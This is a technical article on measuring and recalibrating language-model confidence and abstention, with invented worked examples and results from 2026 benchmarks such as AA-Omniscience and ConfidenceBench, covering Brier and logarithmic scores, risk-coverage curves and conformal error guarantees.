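The score also has two versions for multiple-choice questions. *ConfidenceBench* scores only the chosen option, so a system that guesses among four options and says 25% gets 0.1875. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) adds up the squared errors over all the options, so the same guesses get 0.75. Comparing the two papers' scores directly would make the same guesses look four times as bad in the second paper.

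### Counting pairs for the AUROC

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. The invented data has 835 × 165 = 137,775 such pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 96,250 of them, the two tie in 33,775, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 7,750. Counting ties as half gives

(96,250 + 0.5 × 33,775)/137,775 = 0.82.

For the constant 83.5%, every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

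Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, which is reasonable if users see the raw confidence. AUROC may matter more for a system still in development, because recalibration can't fix a poor ranking.

### The logarithmic score and near-certainty

The logarithmic score is another strictly proper rule. Its penalty is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The two rules differ most on confident errors.

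| Stated confidence in a wrong answer | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The Brier penalty barely distinguishes 99% from 99.9%, although the second claims ten times fewer errors.

The invented system's average logarithmic score is 0.383, better than the 0.448 for always saying 83.5%. If it had given its unanimous answers 99.9% instead of 98%, its Brier score would rise only from 0.114 to 0.115, but its logarithmic score would rise to 0.475. Both rules reward honest probabilities, but the system would then beat the constant 83.5% only on the Brier score. The logarithmic score suits a system whose users stop checking its answers once it sounds certain.

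With the logarithmic score, one wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the average infinite. This is a real risk, since the small models in Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests usually stated exactly 100%. Evaluators usually cap confidence at a value such as 99.9% before scoring. They should report the cap, because it determines how much the most confident errors affect the average.

### Recalibrating with marked answers

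Recalibration adjusts the stated confidences to make them more accurate. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several standard methods, most of them older than current language models.

Temperature scaling adjusts confidence with one number, T. For a single confidence, it raises the odds to the power 1/T, so any T above 1 moves the confidence towards 50%. The engineer picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on answers already marked right or wrong. For the invented system, the best T is about 1.52, which turns odds of 49 to 1 (98%) into about 13 to 1 (93%).

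A logistic fit, also called Platt scaling, adds a second number that shifts every confidence up or down:

ln(new odds) = a × ln(old odds) + b.

The best values here are a = 1.10 and b = −1.43. Isotonic regression, which assumes no formula, replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level. It merges neighbouring levels wherever accuracy would otherwise fall as confidence rises.

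| Method (invented data) | Unanimous | Two against one | All different | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 90% | 60% | 9.1 | 0.114 | 0.383 |
| Temperature scaling | 93% | 81% | 57% | 6.4 | 0.106 | 0.346 |
| Logistic fit | 95% | 73% | 27% | 1.2 | 0.097 | 0.323 |
| Isotonic regression | 95% | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.096 | 0.322 |

Temperature scaling does worst because it can't move a confidence past 50%. The three-way differences need to go from 60% to 30%, and no value of T will do that. (The limit is lower if the engineer rescales the probabilities of all the options in a multiple-choice question. With four options, the top one can fall as far as 25%.)

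Isotonic regression removes all the miscalibration here and leaves the resolution as it was. The AUROC stays at 0.82 because the order of the three groups hasn't changed.

The zero in the last row is not evidence of good calibration until the engineer tests the fit on other questions. Suppose the engineer fits on half the questions, and the system answers 18 of the 50 three-way differences in that half correctly. Isotonic regression would set the confidence for three-way differences to 36%. If the system answers only 12 of 50 correctly in the other half, that confidence is 12 points too high for that half. The study of medical questions in Arabic and English deals with this by splitting the questions in half at random 20 times. Each time, it fits T on one half and measures ECE on the other. It then reports the average and spread of the 20 results.

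Gains from recalibrating real models can be modest. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026) recalibrated open models on five sets of questions. Llama-3-7B's ECE fell from 5.7 points to 5.0 with temperature scaling and to 4.6 with isotonic regression. Isotonic regression did better on all six models for which they give results, but it is more flexible and so more likely to fit noise when marked answers are scarce.

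### When a good average misleads

The choice of bins can completely hide calibration error. Suppose a system gives 500 answers 91% confidence and gets 480 right (96%), and gives another 500 answers 99% confidence and gets 470 right (94%). With ten equal bins, all 1,000 answers fall between 90% and 100%. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty equal bins, the two sets fall into different bins and the ECE is 5 percentage points.

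Smooth ECE replaces bins with a smoothed average in which answers with similar confidence count most, as *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Choosing between binned and smooth ECE can considerably affect a comparison. *ConfidenceBench* gives Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro binned errors of 6.9 and 8.6 points, but smoothed errors of 5.9 and 11.5.

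Small groups cause the opposite problem by making a well-calibrated system appear miscalibrated. ECE uses absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so random gaps in opposite directions don't cancel. In a group of ten answers given at a perfectly calibrated 70%, the average apparent gap is about 11 points. It falls to about 4 points with 100 answers and 1 point with 1,000. For the invented system's group sizes and accuracies, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain the measured 9.1. Evaluators can estimate the uncertainty in ECE by randomly resampling the questions with replacement several hundred times and recalculating it each time.

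A model with a low ECE can still have large errors in some bins. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asked models to fill gaps in proofs and state their confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an ECE of 12 points, but their worst bins were off by 50 and 75 points, respectively. At the highest confidence level, GPT-5.2's error was under 1 point and Gemini 3.1's was 12. A program that accepted only the most confident answers could therefore rely on GPT-5.2's confidence much more than on Gemini 3.1's.

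Errors in different subjects can cancel out in the same way. Suppose two models outvote the third on 100 law questions and 100 geography questions, and the recalibrated system gives each answer 70% confidence. If it gets 50 of the law questions and 90 of the geography questions right, it is perfectly calibrated on the group as a whole, but a lawyer would be using a system that is 20 points overconfident on law. Evaluators should calculate ECE separately for each subject that matters, provided each has enough questions.

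Recalibration can also fail on new kinds of question, as Moon found when moving a conversion from one trivia set to another. It can fail even when the questions stay the same. Sánchez gave six models the same financial questions twice, once with only the relevant documents and once with those documents buried in a full folder. Accuracy fell for all six, by 4 points for GPT-5.6-sol and 18 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. If a system's confidence didn't fall too, a correction fitted using only the relevant documents would overstate accuracy on the full folders by the size of the drop. The marked answers used to fit a correction should come from the conditions in which people will use the system.

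### Composite reliability scores

Some researchers combine calibration with other measures to get one score per model. Salla and colleagues average three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- calibration: 1 − ECE/(the largest ECE among the models tested)
- robustness: the share of its accuracy that a model keeps when the questions contain typos, paraphrases or hostile rewording
- uncertainty: (AUROC − 0.5)/0.5.

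They suggest that a model scoring 0.8 or more is suitable for use with minimal supervision, and that a model scoring between 0.6 and 0.8 needs human oversight.

A model's calibration score depends on which other models are in the test. Falcon-7B gets zero because its ECE of 6.2 points was the largest of the ten models. Adding the invented system, which has an ECE of 9.1 points, would raise Falcon's score to 0.32 without any change to Falcon.

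Averaging also lets a high score on one measure make up for a zero on another. The system that always reports 83.5% confidence would get 1 for calibration and 0 for uncertainty. If it kept 90% of its accuracy when the wording changed, its composite would be 0.63. That would put it in the tier for human oversight, although its confidence wouldn't help the human decide which answers to check. The formula also leaves out accuracy itself, since robustness measures only the share retained, so a model that was nearly always wrong could score well.

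Publishing the component scores at least lets readers check the composite score. For the three lowest-ranked models, the composite scores that Salla and colleagues report do not match the averages of their components. Mistral-7B has a reported composite of 0.63, but its components average 0.58, which would put it in the lowest tier.

### How well calibrated current models are

Published figures for 2026 models vary widely with question difficulty. *ConfidenceBench* asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions cover spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A human volunteer also answered them, with internet access and one minute per question.

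| | Accuracy | ECE in points | Brier score | Brier score of a constant at that accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 6.9 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 8.6 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5.3 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 12.4 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34.4 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last column shows the base uncertainty, which is the Brier score each would get by always stating its own accuracy as its confidence. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score because Gemini got more questions right, while Opus's confidence was more informative. Opus's score was 0.079 better than its base uncertainty, and Gemini's was 0.040 better. The volunteer's confidence was the most informative.

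*ConfidenceBench* describes five models, including Opus 4.1, as scoring worse than the 0.1875 that random guessing with 25% confidence would get. This standard is harsh, because a model that was right half the time and always stated 50% confidence would score 0.25 and also fail. Opus 4.1 scored better than it would have by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence, so its confidence ratings were of some use, whereas Flash-Lite's were worse than having none.

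Several recent models are underconfident on easy questions. In Sánchez's chart-reading quiz, Qwen3.8-Max had an average confidence of 90% and was right 96% of the time, while Grok-4.6 had an average confidence of 89% and was right 94% of the time. Four of the six models were underconfident, by 1.5 to 7.8 points. Gemini-3.1-Pro was overconfident by a large margin.

Results are very different on the expert-level questions of *Humanity's Last Exam*, for which Scale Labs' leaderboard reports root-mean-square calibration error based on the confidence that models state. When the exam first appeared, models had errors above 80 points and accuracy below 10%. The most accurate model now listed gets 54.8% right with an error of 39 points, and the lowest error of any model is 20 points. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article names the models behind some of the leaderboard's figures as of May 2026.

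| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

Part of this overconfidence arises because the exam includes only questions that several leading models had failed or had answered no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence, and a test keeps only the 200 it got wrong. The model would be 80 points overconfident on that test. The models used for filtering are older than those in the table, so the effect on newer ones is probably smaller, but different models often get the same questions wrong.

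Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. An outside investigation estimated that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. Those two subjects make up about 18% of the exam, so this would affect roughly 5% of all questions, far too few to explain the errors in the table.

A model's overconfidence therefore depends on the questions, and correcting for it everywhere would be a mistake. A correction fitted on expert-level questions would make most of the models in the chart quiz even more underconfident. None of these named results covers the strongest models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

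### Calibrating a whole panel

A panel's vote share, the fraction of models behind the winning answer, can overstate or understate the probability that the answer is correct. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in panels that combined four small open models, each with five different prompts, and answered questions from five benchmarks. On school mathematics problems, with no communication between agents, the vote share was too low because the models that were wrong split their votes among many different answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the vote share was too high when each agent read the answers of those before it.

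The models were tested in five arrangements: independent answers, a debate, a chain, a hub that reads the other models' answers, and a tree that passes answers upward. The table gives averages over all the arrangements and benchmarks.

| Source of confidence | ECE in points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share | 18.0 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with a logistic fit | 8.2 | 0.728 |
| Vote share with isotonic regression | 7.7 | 0.717 |
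| A model reads the panel's answers and states a probability | 23.8 | 0.706 |
| Jiang's method of analysing disagreement | 7.1 | 0.735 |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 5.6 | 0.836 |

Standard recalibration more than halved the ECE but did not improve the ranking, as in the invented data. Asking another model to judge the panel worked less well than using the raw vote share.

Huang and colleagues' own method, CAGE-CAL, is designed to infer how the agreement came about. It represents the panel as a network that records which agents saw each other's answers and how often each pair had been right or wrong together on similar training questions. It builds a second network from a run in which the same agents answered the same question alone. A trained model compares the two networks and estimates the probability that the panel's answer is right.

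Comparing the two runs contributed less than the paper's title suggests. The network from the actual discussion alone gave an AUROC of 0.813, and adding the run without communication raised it only to 0.819. The largest gain over Jiang's method, from 0.66 to 0.90, came on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks. CAGE-CAL also uses the content of the answers, so it may partly have learned which tasks are hard for the panel. That would be useful on those tasks but might not help on others.

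CAGE-CAL's best result came when Huang and colleagues trained the methods on four arrangements and tested them on the fifth. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose only from 5.6 to 6.6 points, while that of Jiang's method rose from 7.1 to 15.8. A developer who switches from a vote to a debate should therefore recalibrate, at least when using a simpler method.

Replacing a model in the panel can cause the same problem. Suppose the recalibrated invented system gets a new model C, and the panel now agrees on 100 questions that used to split it. If the panel's answer is right on 70 of these, as before, the system would have 800 unanimous answers, of which 735 are right. Its accuracy on them would be 92%, but its stated confidence would be 95%. This error arises even if the new C is as accurate as the old one. A provider can also update a model without changing its name, so evaluators should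 keep a fixed set of marked questions and rerun it regularly. If the models answer separately, only the new one has to be rerun. If they discuss their answers, the whole panel has to be rerun, because any of the other models may respond differently to the new one.

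## Measuring abstention

After recalibration, the invented system gives 95% confidence to its unanimous answers, 70% to its two-against-one answers and 30% to its answers when all three models differ. It can use those figures to decide which questions to decline. An evaluator needs both coverage (the share of questions answered) and selective risk (the share of those answers that are wrong) to judge how well it does this.

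If the invented system answers all 1,000 questions, its risk is 16.5%. If it declines the 100 questions that drew three different answers, coverage falls to 90% and risk to 10.6%, because 95 of the remaining 900 answers are wrong. If it answers only the 700 unanimous questions, risk falls to 5%.

### Two kinds of abstention error

A system can give an answer it should have withheld, or withhold an answer that would have been right. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

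| Policy (invented data) | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 165 | 0 |
| Abstain when all three models differ | 95 | 30 |
| Answer only when unanimous | 35 | 170 |
| Always abstain | 0 | 835 |

An ordinary test doesn't measure how many right answers a system withheld, because "I don't know" gives the evaluator no answer to mark. A multi-model system usually has a majority answer before it abstains, and the evaluator can mark that answer from the logs. With a single model, the evaluator can ask the question again and forbid abstaining. Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. The model first declined 63% of the questions and answered 16.0% correctly. When it couldn't abstain, its accuracy rose to 21.8%. Assuming it repeated its original right answers, only about 9% of the answers it had withheld would have been right.

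With a panel, the evaluator also has to decide which model's answer counts. In the 90 splits where the invented system passed over another model's right answer, the fault was in the voting rule rather than in the decision to abstain.

Unanswerable questions, such as those in AbstentionBench, need a separate count, because abstaining on them can't withhold a right answer.

### The risk-coverage curve

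A risk-coverage curve shows the trade-off between the error rate and the share of questions answered at every confidence threshold. The evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident, adds them one at a time, and plots the error rate against the share of questions answered after each addition.

The invented system's curve stays at about 5% up to a coverage of 70%, because the unanimous answers all have the same confidence and the evaluator can only add them in random order. The curve then rises to 10.6% at 90% coverage and 16.5% at full coverage. No threshold can bring the risk below 5%. Lowering it further would require another signal, such as each model's self-consistency, that separates some of the 35 unanimous errors from the 665 unanimous correct answers.

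The left end of a real curve is often jagged because the error rate there depends on only the first few answers. The curve can also start high if the system assigns its highest confidence to some wrong answers.

The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 6.5% for the invented system. Random confidence would give 16.5%, and confidence that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would give 1.4%.

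The area depends heavily on accuracy. A system that is right 95% of the time but has random confidence gets an area of 5%, which is better than the invented system's. Subtracting the best possible area for each system's accuracy still leaves the invented system slightly worse, at 5.0 points against 4.9. A better comparison is how far each system gets from random confidence towards a perfect ranking, which is 67% of the way for the invented system and 0% for the other.

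The area also includes coverage levels that nobody would use. If a developer needs the system to answer at least 80% of questions, the risk at 80% coverage (8.1% here) is more useful than the average.

### AA-Omniscience

The main public leaderboard that penalizes wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. It had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place.

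Models answer from memory, without search or other tools. The prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't state the penalty. Another model grades each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For the coal question, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

The two main measures are

net score = 100 × (right − wrong)/(all questions)

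hallucination rate = wrong/(wrong + partly right + not attempted).

The net score runs from −100 to 100. Its penalty of 1 for each wrong answer puts the threshold for answering at 50% confidence. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't get right, including those it declined to answer.

At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score of 36 models, at 4.8. Only two others, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4, scored above zero. The accuracy and hallucination rates in the table come from the paper and from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the other figures are calculated from them. The last column leaves out partly right answers.

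| Model at launch | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong (calculated) | Net score (calculated) | Share of answers wrong (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 5 | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | 58% |

Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model tested, and it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. But there were so many of these that more than half of the answers it did give were wrong. Someone choosing a model by hallucination rate alone could easily assume that Haiku's answers were the most dependable.

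The rankings also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. This is some evidence for routing questions to different models by subject and for measuring abstention separately in each subject.

The questions are all in English and draw heavily on American and British sources, and GPT-5 may have written them in a way that suits its own family of models. The difficulty filter also makes error rates much higher than they would be on everyday questions.

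The grading is lenient toward hedged answers. In one grading example, a response says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is right, and the grader should mark the response as not attempted. A multi-model system that admitted uncertainty and listed both names would therefore score zero, just like one that listed nothing, even if the user could tell which name was right.

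### Version 1.1 and the current scores

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It also changed the grading model from Gemini 2.5 Flash to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are harder, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

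An evaluator can try the test on a multi-model system using a new public set of questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in December 2026, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, 12%. Fable 5.2 did not give a correct answer to 21% of the questions, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. The net score and accuracy are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

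The same calculation works for Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of 43 on the original questions, and Artificial Analysis (2026) put its accuracy at 67.2%. These figures imply that it answered 24.2% of the questions wrong and had a hallucination rate of 74%, close to the published 72.6%. The difference is due to rounding.

Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, but about 13% of its answers marked right or wrong are wrong (12 of every 91). The rate can also rise when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30. Its hallucination rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate rises to 10/20, or 50%.

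A net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, can hide an increase in both. Fable 5.1 was right on 67.2% of the original questions and its predecessor, Fable 5, on 65.4%. Based on the published hallucination rates, Fable 5.1 was wrong on about 23.8% and Fable 5 on about 22.0%. Both percentages rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. A user would have been better off with the older model if a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right answer did good, although both models would score below zero at that penalty.

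The leading entry on the leaderboard, Fable 5.2, is labeled "Default Fallback", which makes it, to a small extent, a multi-model system. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 with this setting, requests that triggered a safety filter went to Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, which produced about 4% of the output across the company's full set of tests.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on version 1.1, at 4%. It answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. But its net score was no higher than the third-placed entry's 64, so it answered at most about 66% correctly. Which model is better depends on how much harm errors cause. With a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, while Carbon would score above zero if it answered more than about 30% of the questions correctly.

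A developer could combine Fable and Carbon by withholding Fable's answer whenever Carbon declines to answer. This would help only if Fable's errors were concentrated on the questions Carbon declines.

### How the measures rank the same policies

The invented system can score very differently on these measures with no change to its three models. The last column combines accuracy and hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis does in its overall Intelligence Index, with up to 10 points for accuracy and up to 5 for avoiding hallucination.

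| Policy (invented data) | Accuracy | Selective risk | Net score | Hallucination rate | Index points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 83.5% | 16.5% | 67 | 100% | 8.4 |
| Abstain when all three models differ | 80.5% | 10.6% | 71 | 49% | 10.6 |
| Answer only when unanimous | 66.5% | 5% | 63 | 10% | 11.1 |
| Always abstain | 0% | Undefined | 0 | 0% | 5.0 |

Accuracy is highest when the system answers everything, the net score is highest when it abstains only on three-way differences, and the index points are highest when it answers only if the models are unanimous. The hallucination rate is lowest when the system never answers. It is 100% for any system that always gives a definite answer and makes at least one error, so such a system would score the same whether it got 999 of 1,000 questions right or none.

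Some of the smallest models have very low hallucination rates. LFM3-1.7B, with about 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. On the original questions, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. Models that small can't store many of the facts being tested, so they probably got these rates by declining nearly every question. Fable 5, by contrast, ranked first on net score and accuracy but only 15th on hallucination rate, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

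The net score has a milder version of the same problem. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth out of 36 at launch, although every model actually attempted at least 42% of the questions. They suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty for a wrong answer to 0.5. This would raise the scores of models that answer, but guessing would then improve a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above one in three.

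Zero seems a fair score for a system that always abstains, since it neither helps nor misleads anyone. The ranking looked odd because most of the other models scored below zero at a penalty of 1. The index points are harder to defend, because a system that always abstained would get 5, while one that answered everything and was right 40% of the time would get only 4. Evaluators should publish the numbers of right, wrong, partly right and declined answers so that readers can calculate the measure that suits them.

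### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer may want to promise that at most 5% of a system's answers will be wrong. The invented system seems to meet this limit when it answers only the questions on which its models all agree, making 35 errors in 700 answers. But if its true error rate were 6%, it would still make 35 errors or fewer in about 15% of tests of that size. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a confidence signal that ranks errors well does not by itself certify the error rate among the selected answers.

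To get a guarantee, the developer compares the target with an upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. The Clopper–Pearson limit is the error rate u at which the system would have only a 5% chance of making so few errors. For e errors in n answers, it solves

Σ C(n, j) uʲ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = 0.05,

where the sum runs from j = 0 to e and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. For 35 errors in 700, u is about 6.6%, so these results support a promise of 7% but not one of 5%. To certify 5% with 700 answers, the system could make at most 25 errors.

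*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes using this limit to choose a threshold. A careful version has four steps:

1. Collect marked questions that played no part in building or tuning the system.
2. List the possible thresholds from strictest to loosest before looking at the results.
3. Starting with the strictest, calculate the upper limit for the answers that each threshold accepts.
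4. Stop at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the target, and use the one before it.

| Answers accepted (invented data) | Errors | Observed risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 35 of 700 | 5% | 6.6% |
| Unanimous and two against one | 95 of 900 | 10.6% | 12.4% |
| All | 165 of 1,000 | 16.5% | 18.6% |

With a target of 10%, the system should answer only when all three models agree. With a target of 15%, it can also answer when two models outvote the third. No threshold meets a target of 5%, so the system must either abstain on every question or use a better signal.

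The fixed order matters because trying many thresholds gives a bad one more chances to pass by luck. If 20 thresholds were all slightly too loose and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Real thresholds accept overlapping sets of answers, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Learn then Test, a general method for this kind of guarantee, corrects for testing many settings, for example by stopping at the first failure.

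Tuning a threshold on separate data provides a guarantee only if the method also accounts for chance. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) borrows the idea of a held-out set from methods that do this, but explicitly does not claim their guarantee for its own thresholds.

### How much abstention a target requires

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a formula for the least a system must abstain to reach a target. Suppose that answers are simply right or wrong, the system's error rate without abstaining is μ, and the target is α. If the system answers a share p of the questions, its errors can't exceed αp on those plus 1 − p on the rest, even if every declined answer would have been wrong. So μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which gives

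share declined ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

In one of the paper's examples, models pick out names of people, places and organisations in news text. A model with 72 billion parameters has an error rate of 24%, so to reach 10% it must abstain on at least 15.6% of cases. A model with 3 billion parameters has an error rate of 42% and must abstain on at least 35.6%.

For the invented system, reaching a 5% error rate requires declining at least (0.165 − 0.05)/0.95, or 12.1% of questions. It actually has to decline 30%, even without allowing for chance. The extra 18 points arise because its confidence doesn't rank errors perfectly, so it withholds 170 right answers along with 130 wrong ones. A developer can use the formula before calibration. If even the minimum is more than users would accept, the system needs better models or a looser target.

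### What the guarantee covers

Many of these methods belong to conformal prediction, a family of techniques that use held-out data to give guarantees without assuming how the model works. The guarantees can differ, so a reader has to check which one a developer is claiming.

Some methods guarantee that a set of candidate answers contains a good one. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) cites Conformal Language Modeling, which tunes how many responses to sample and which to keep so that the set includes an acceptable answer with high probability. This suits a system that reports disagreement. If the invented system showed every candidate answer on its splits, the right one would be among those shown on 925 of the 1,000 questions. The upper limit on the failure rate is about 9%, so the developer could promise that users will see the right answer at least 90%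 of the time. The promise would not help them recognise it. (Papers on these methods call this success rate "coverage", which can cause confusion with the share of questions answered.)

Other methods limit the error rate among the answers that the system gives. One called COIN uses upper confidence limits, as in the procedure above, so the developer can be highly confident that the chosen threshold meets the target. Another, LEC, treats the limit as a budget. Each answer adds α to the budget and each error uses up 1, so the total

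errors − α × answers

must be zero or less on average. With a target of 10%, the invented system's unanimous answers give 35 − 70 = −35, which is well within the budget. Adding the two-against-one answers gives 95 − 90 = 5, which exceeds it. LEC is less conservative than COIN and also works for systems that route questions between models.

A guarantee about the average error rate still allows some batches to have a higher one. An average of 5% could mean that half of all batches have no errors and the other half have 10%. Methods that control the false discovery rate, the expected share of errors among the selected answers, guarantee only the average. That may be fine for a company that processes thousands of batches but not for a hospital that relies on a single one.

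A limit on errors per question asked can be even more misleading. If a system answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 40 wrong, its errors amount to only 4% of the questions asked but 40% of the answers given. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration* treats methods that differ in this way as controlling different things and does not give them a general ranking from weak to strong.

Some uses also need a finer measure than right or wrong. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends guarantees to errors of different sizes. For example, when a system predicts a patient's health outcome, a near miss may do less harm than a large error. A developer could use the same idea to count a wrong drug dose as worse than a wrong date.

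### When the guarantee fails

The main assumption is that future questions resemble the held-out ones closely enough to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change their statistical pattern. Suppose that 600 of the invented system's 700 unanimous answers concern everyday subjects, with 12 errors, and 100 concern medicine, with 23 errors. The error rate is 5% overall, but 2% on everyday subjects and 23% on medicine. If half of the answers later concern medicine, the error rate will be 12.5%, almost twice the certified 6.6%.

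A single threshold would be a problem for a doctor even if the mix of questions never changed. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* stresses that one threshold can keep the overall error rate within its limit while the rate on a group of hard questions greatly exceeds it, and that collecting more data will not solve this. Each group that matters needs its own limit. But estimates for smaller groups have wider margins, so 5 errors in 100 medical answers would give an upper bound of about 10% on the error rate.

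The guarantee also depends on how accurately the judge marks answers. If the judge accepts one in five wrong answers as right, 35 recorded errors mean about 44 real ones, and the upper limit rises from 6.6% to about 8%. Correcting for sample size will not reveal this. The limit also fails if the evaluator counts repeated answers to the same question as independent, or if a provider updates one of the models after calibration.

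Even when every assumption holds, a 95% guarantee allows a 5% chance that the true error rate is above the limit. If a company certified 20 systems this way, it should expect up to one of them, on average, to exceed its limit.

When the questions change over time, a system can keep adjusting its abstention threshold while in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this with only partial feedback on each answer, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary controls that feedback. The guarantee is weak at first because the amount by which the error rate can exceed its target shrinks in proportion to √(ln H/T), where H is the number of candidate rules for abstaining and T is the number of questions so far. With 100 rules, this expression is 0.07 after 1,000 questions and 0.007 after 100,000. If the constant in front of it is about 1, a system with a 5%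 target could have a 12% error rate over its first 1,000 questions and still meet the guarantee.

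## Testing for mistakes the models share

The hypothetical system gives 700 unanimous answers, of which 35 are wrong, and the votes alone can't distinguish those from the 665 correct ones. How much to trust a unanimous answer depends on how often the models are wrong together. The most direct way to measure this is to grade each model's answers separately.

All three invented models are wrong on 75 of the 1,000 questions. The models are wrong 20.2% of the time on average, so if their errors were independent, all three would be wrong on only about 8 questions (0.202³ × 1,000). All three give the same wrong answer on 35 of the 75. If every question had three wrong answers and the models chose among them at random, all three would match on about 8 of the 75 (one in nine).

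### Allowing for difficulty

Differences in question difficulty may explain some of the gap between 75 and 8. In the earlier example of models that are right 95% of the time on half the questions and 65% on the other half, all three would be wrong on about 22 questions in 1,000. That number rises to about 63 if difficulty varies more, with each model missing 85% of 100 very hard questions and 13% of the other 900.

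An evaluator can adjust for difficulty in four steps:

1. Rate each question's difficulty without using the panel's answers, for example by how often people or models outside the panel get it right.
2. Sort the questions into groups of similar difficulty.
3. Within each group, multiply the models' error rates to get the share of questions that independent models would all miss.
4. Add up the expected number of shared failures and compare it with the actual number.

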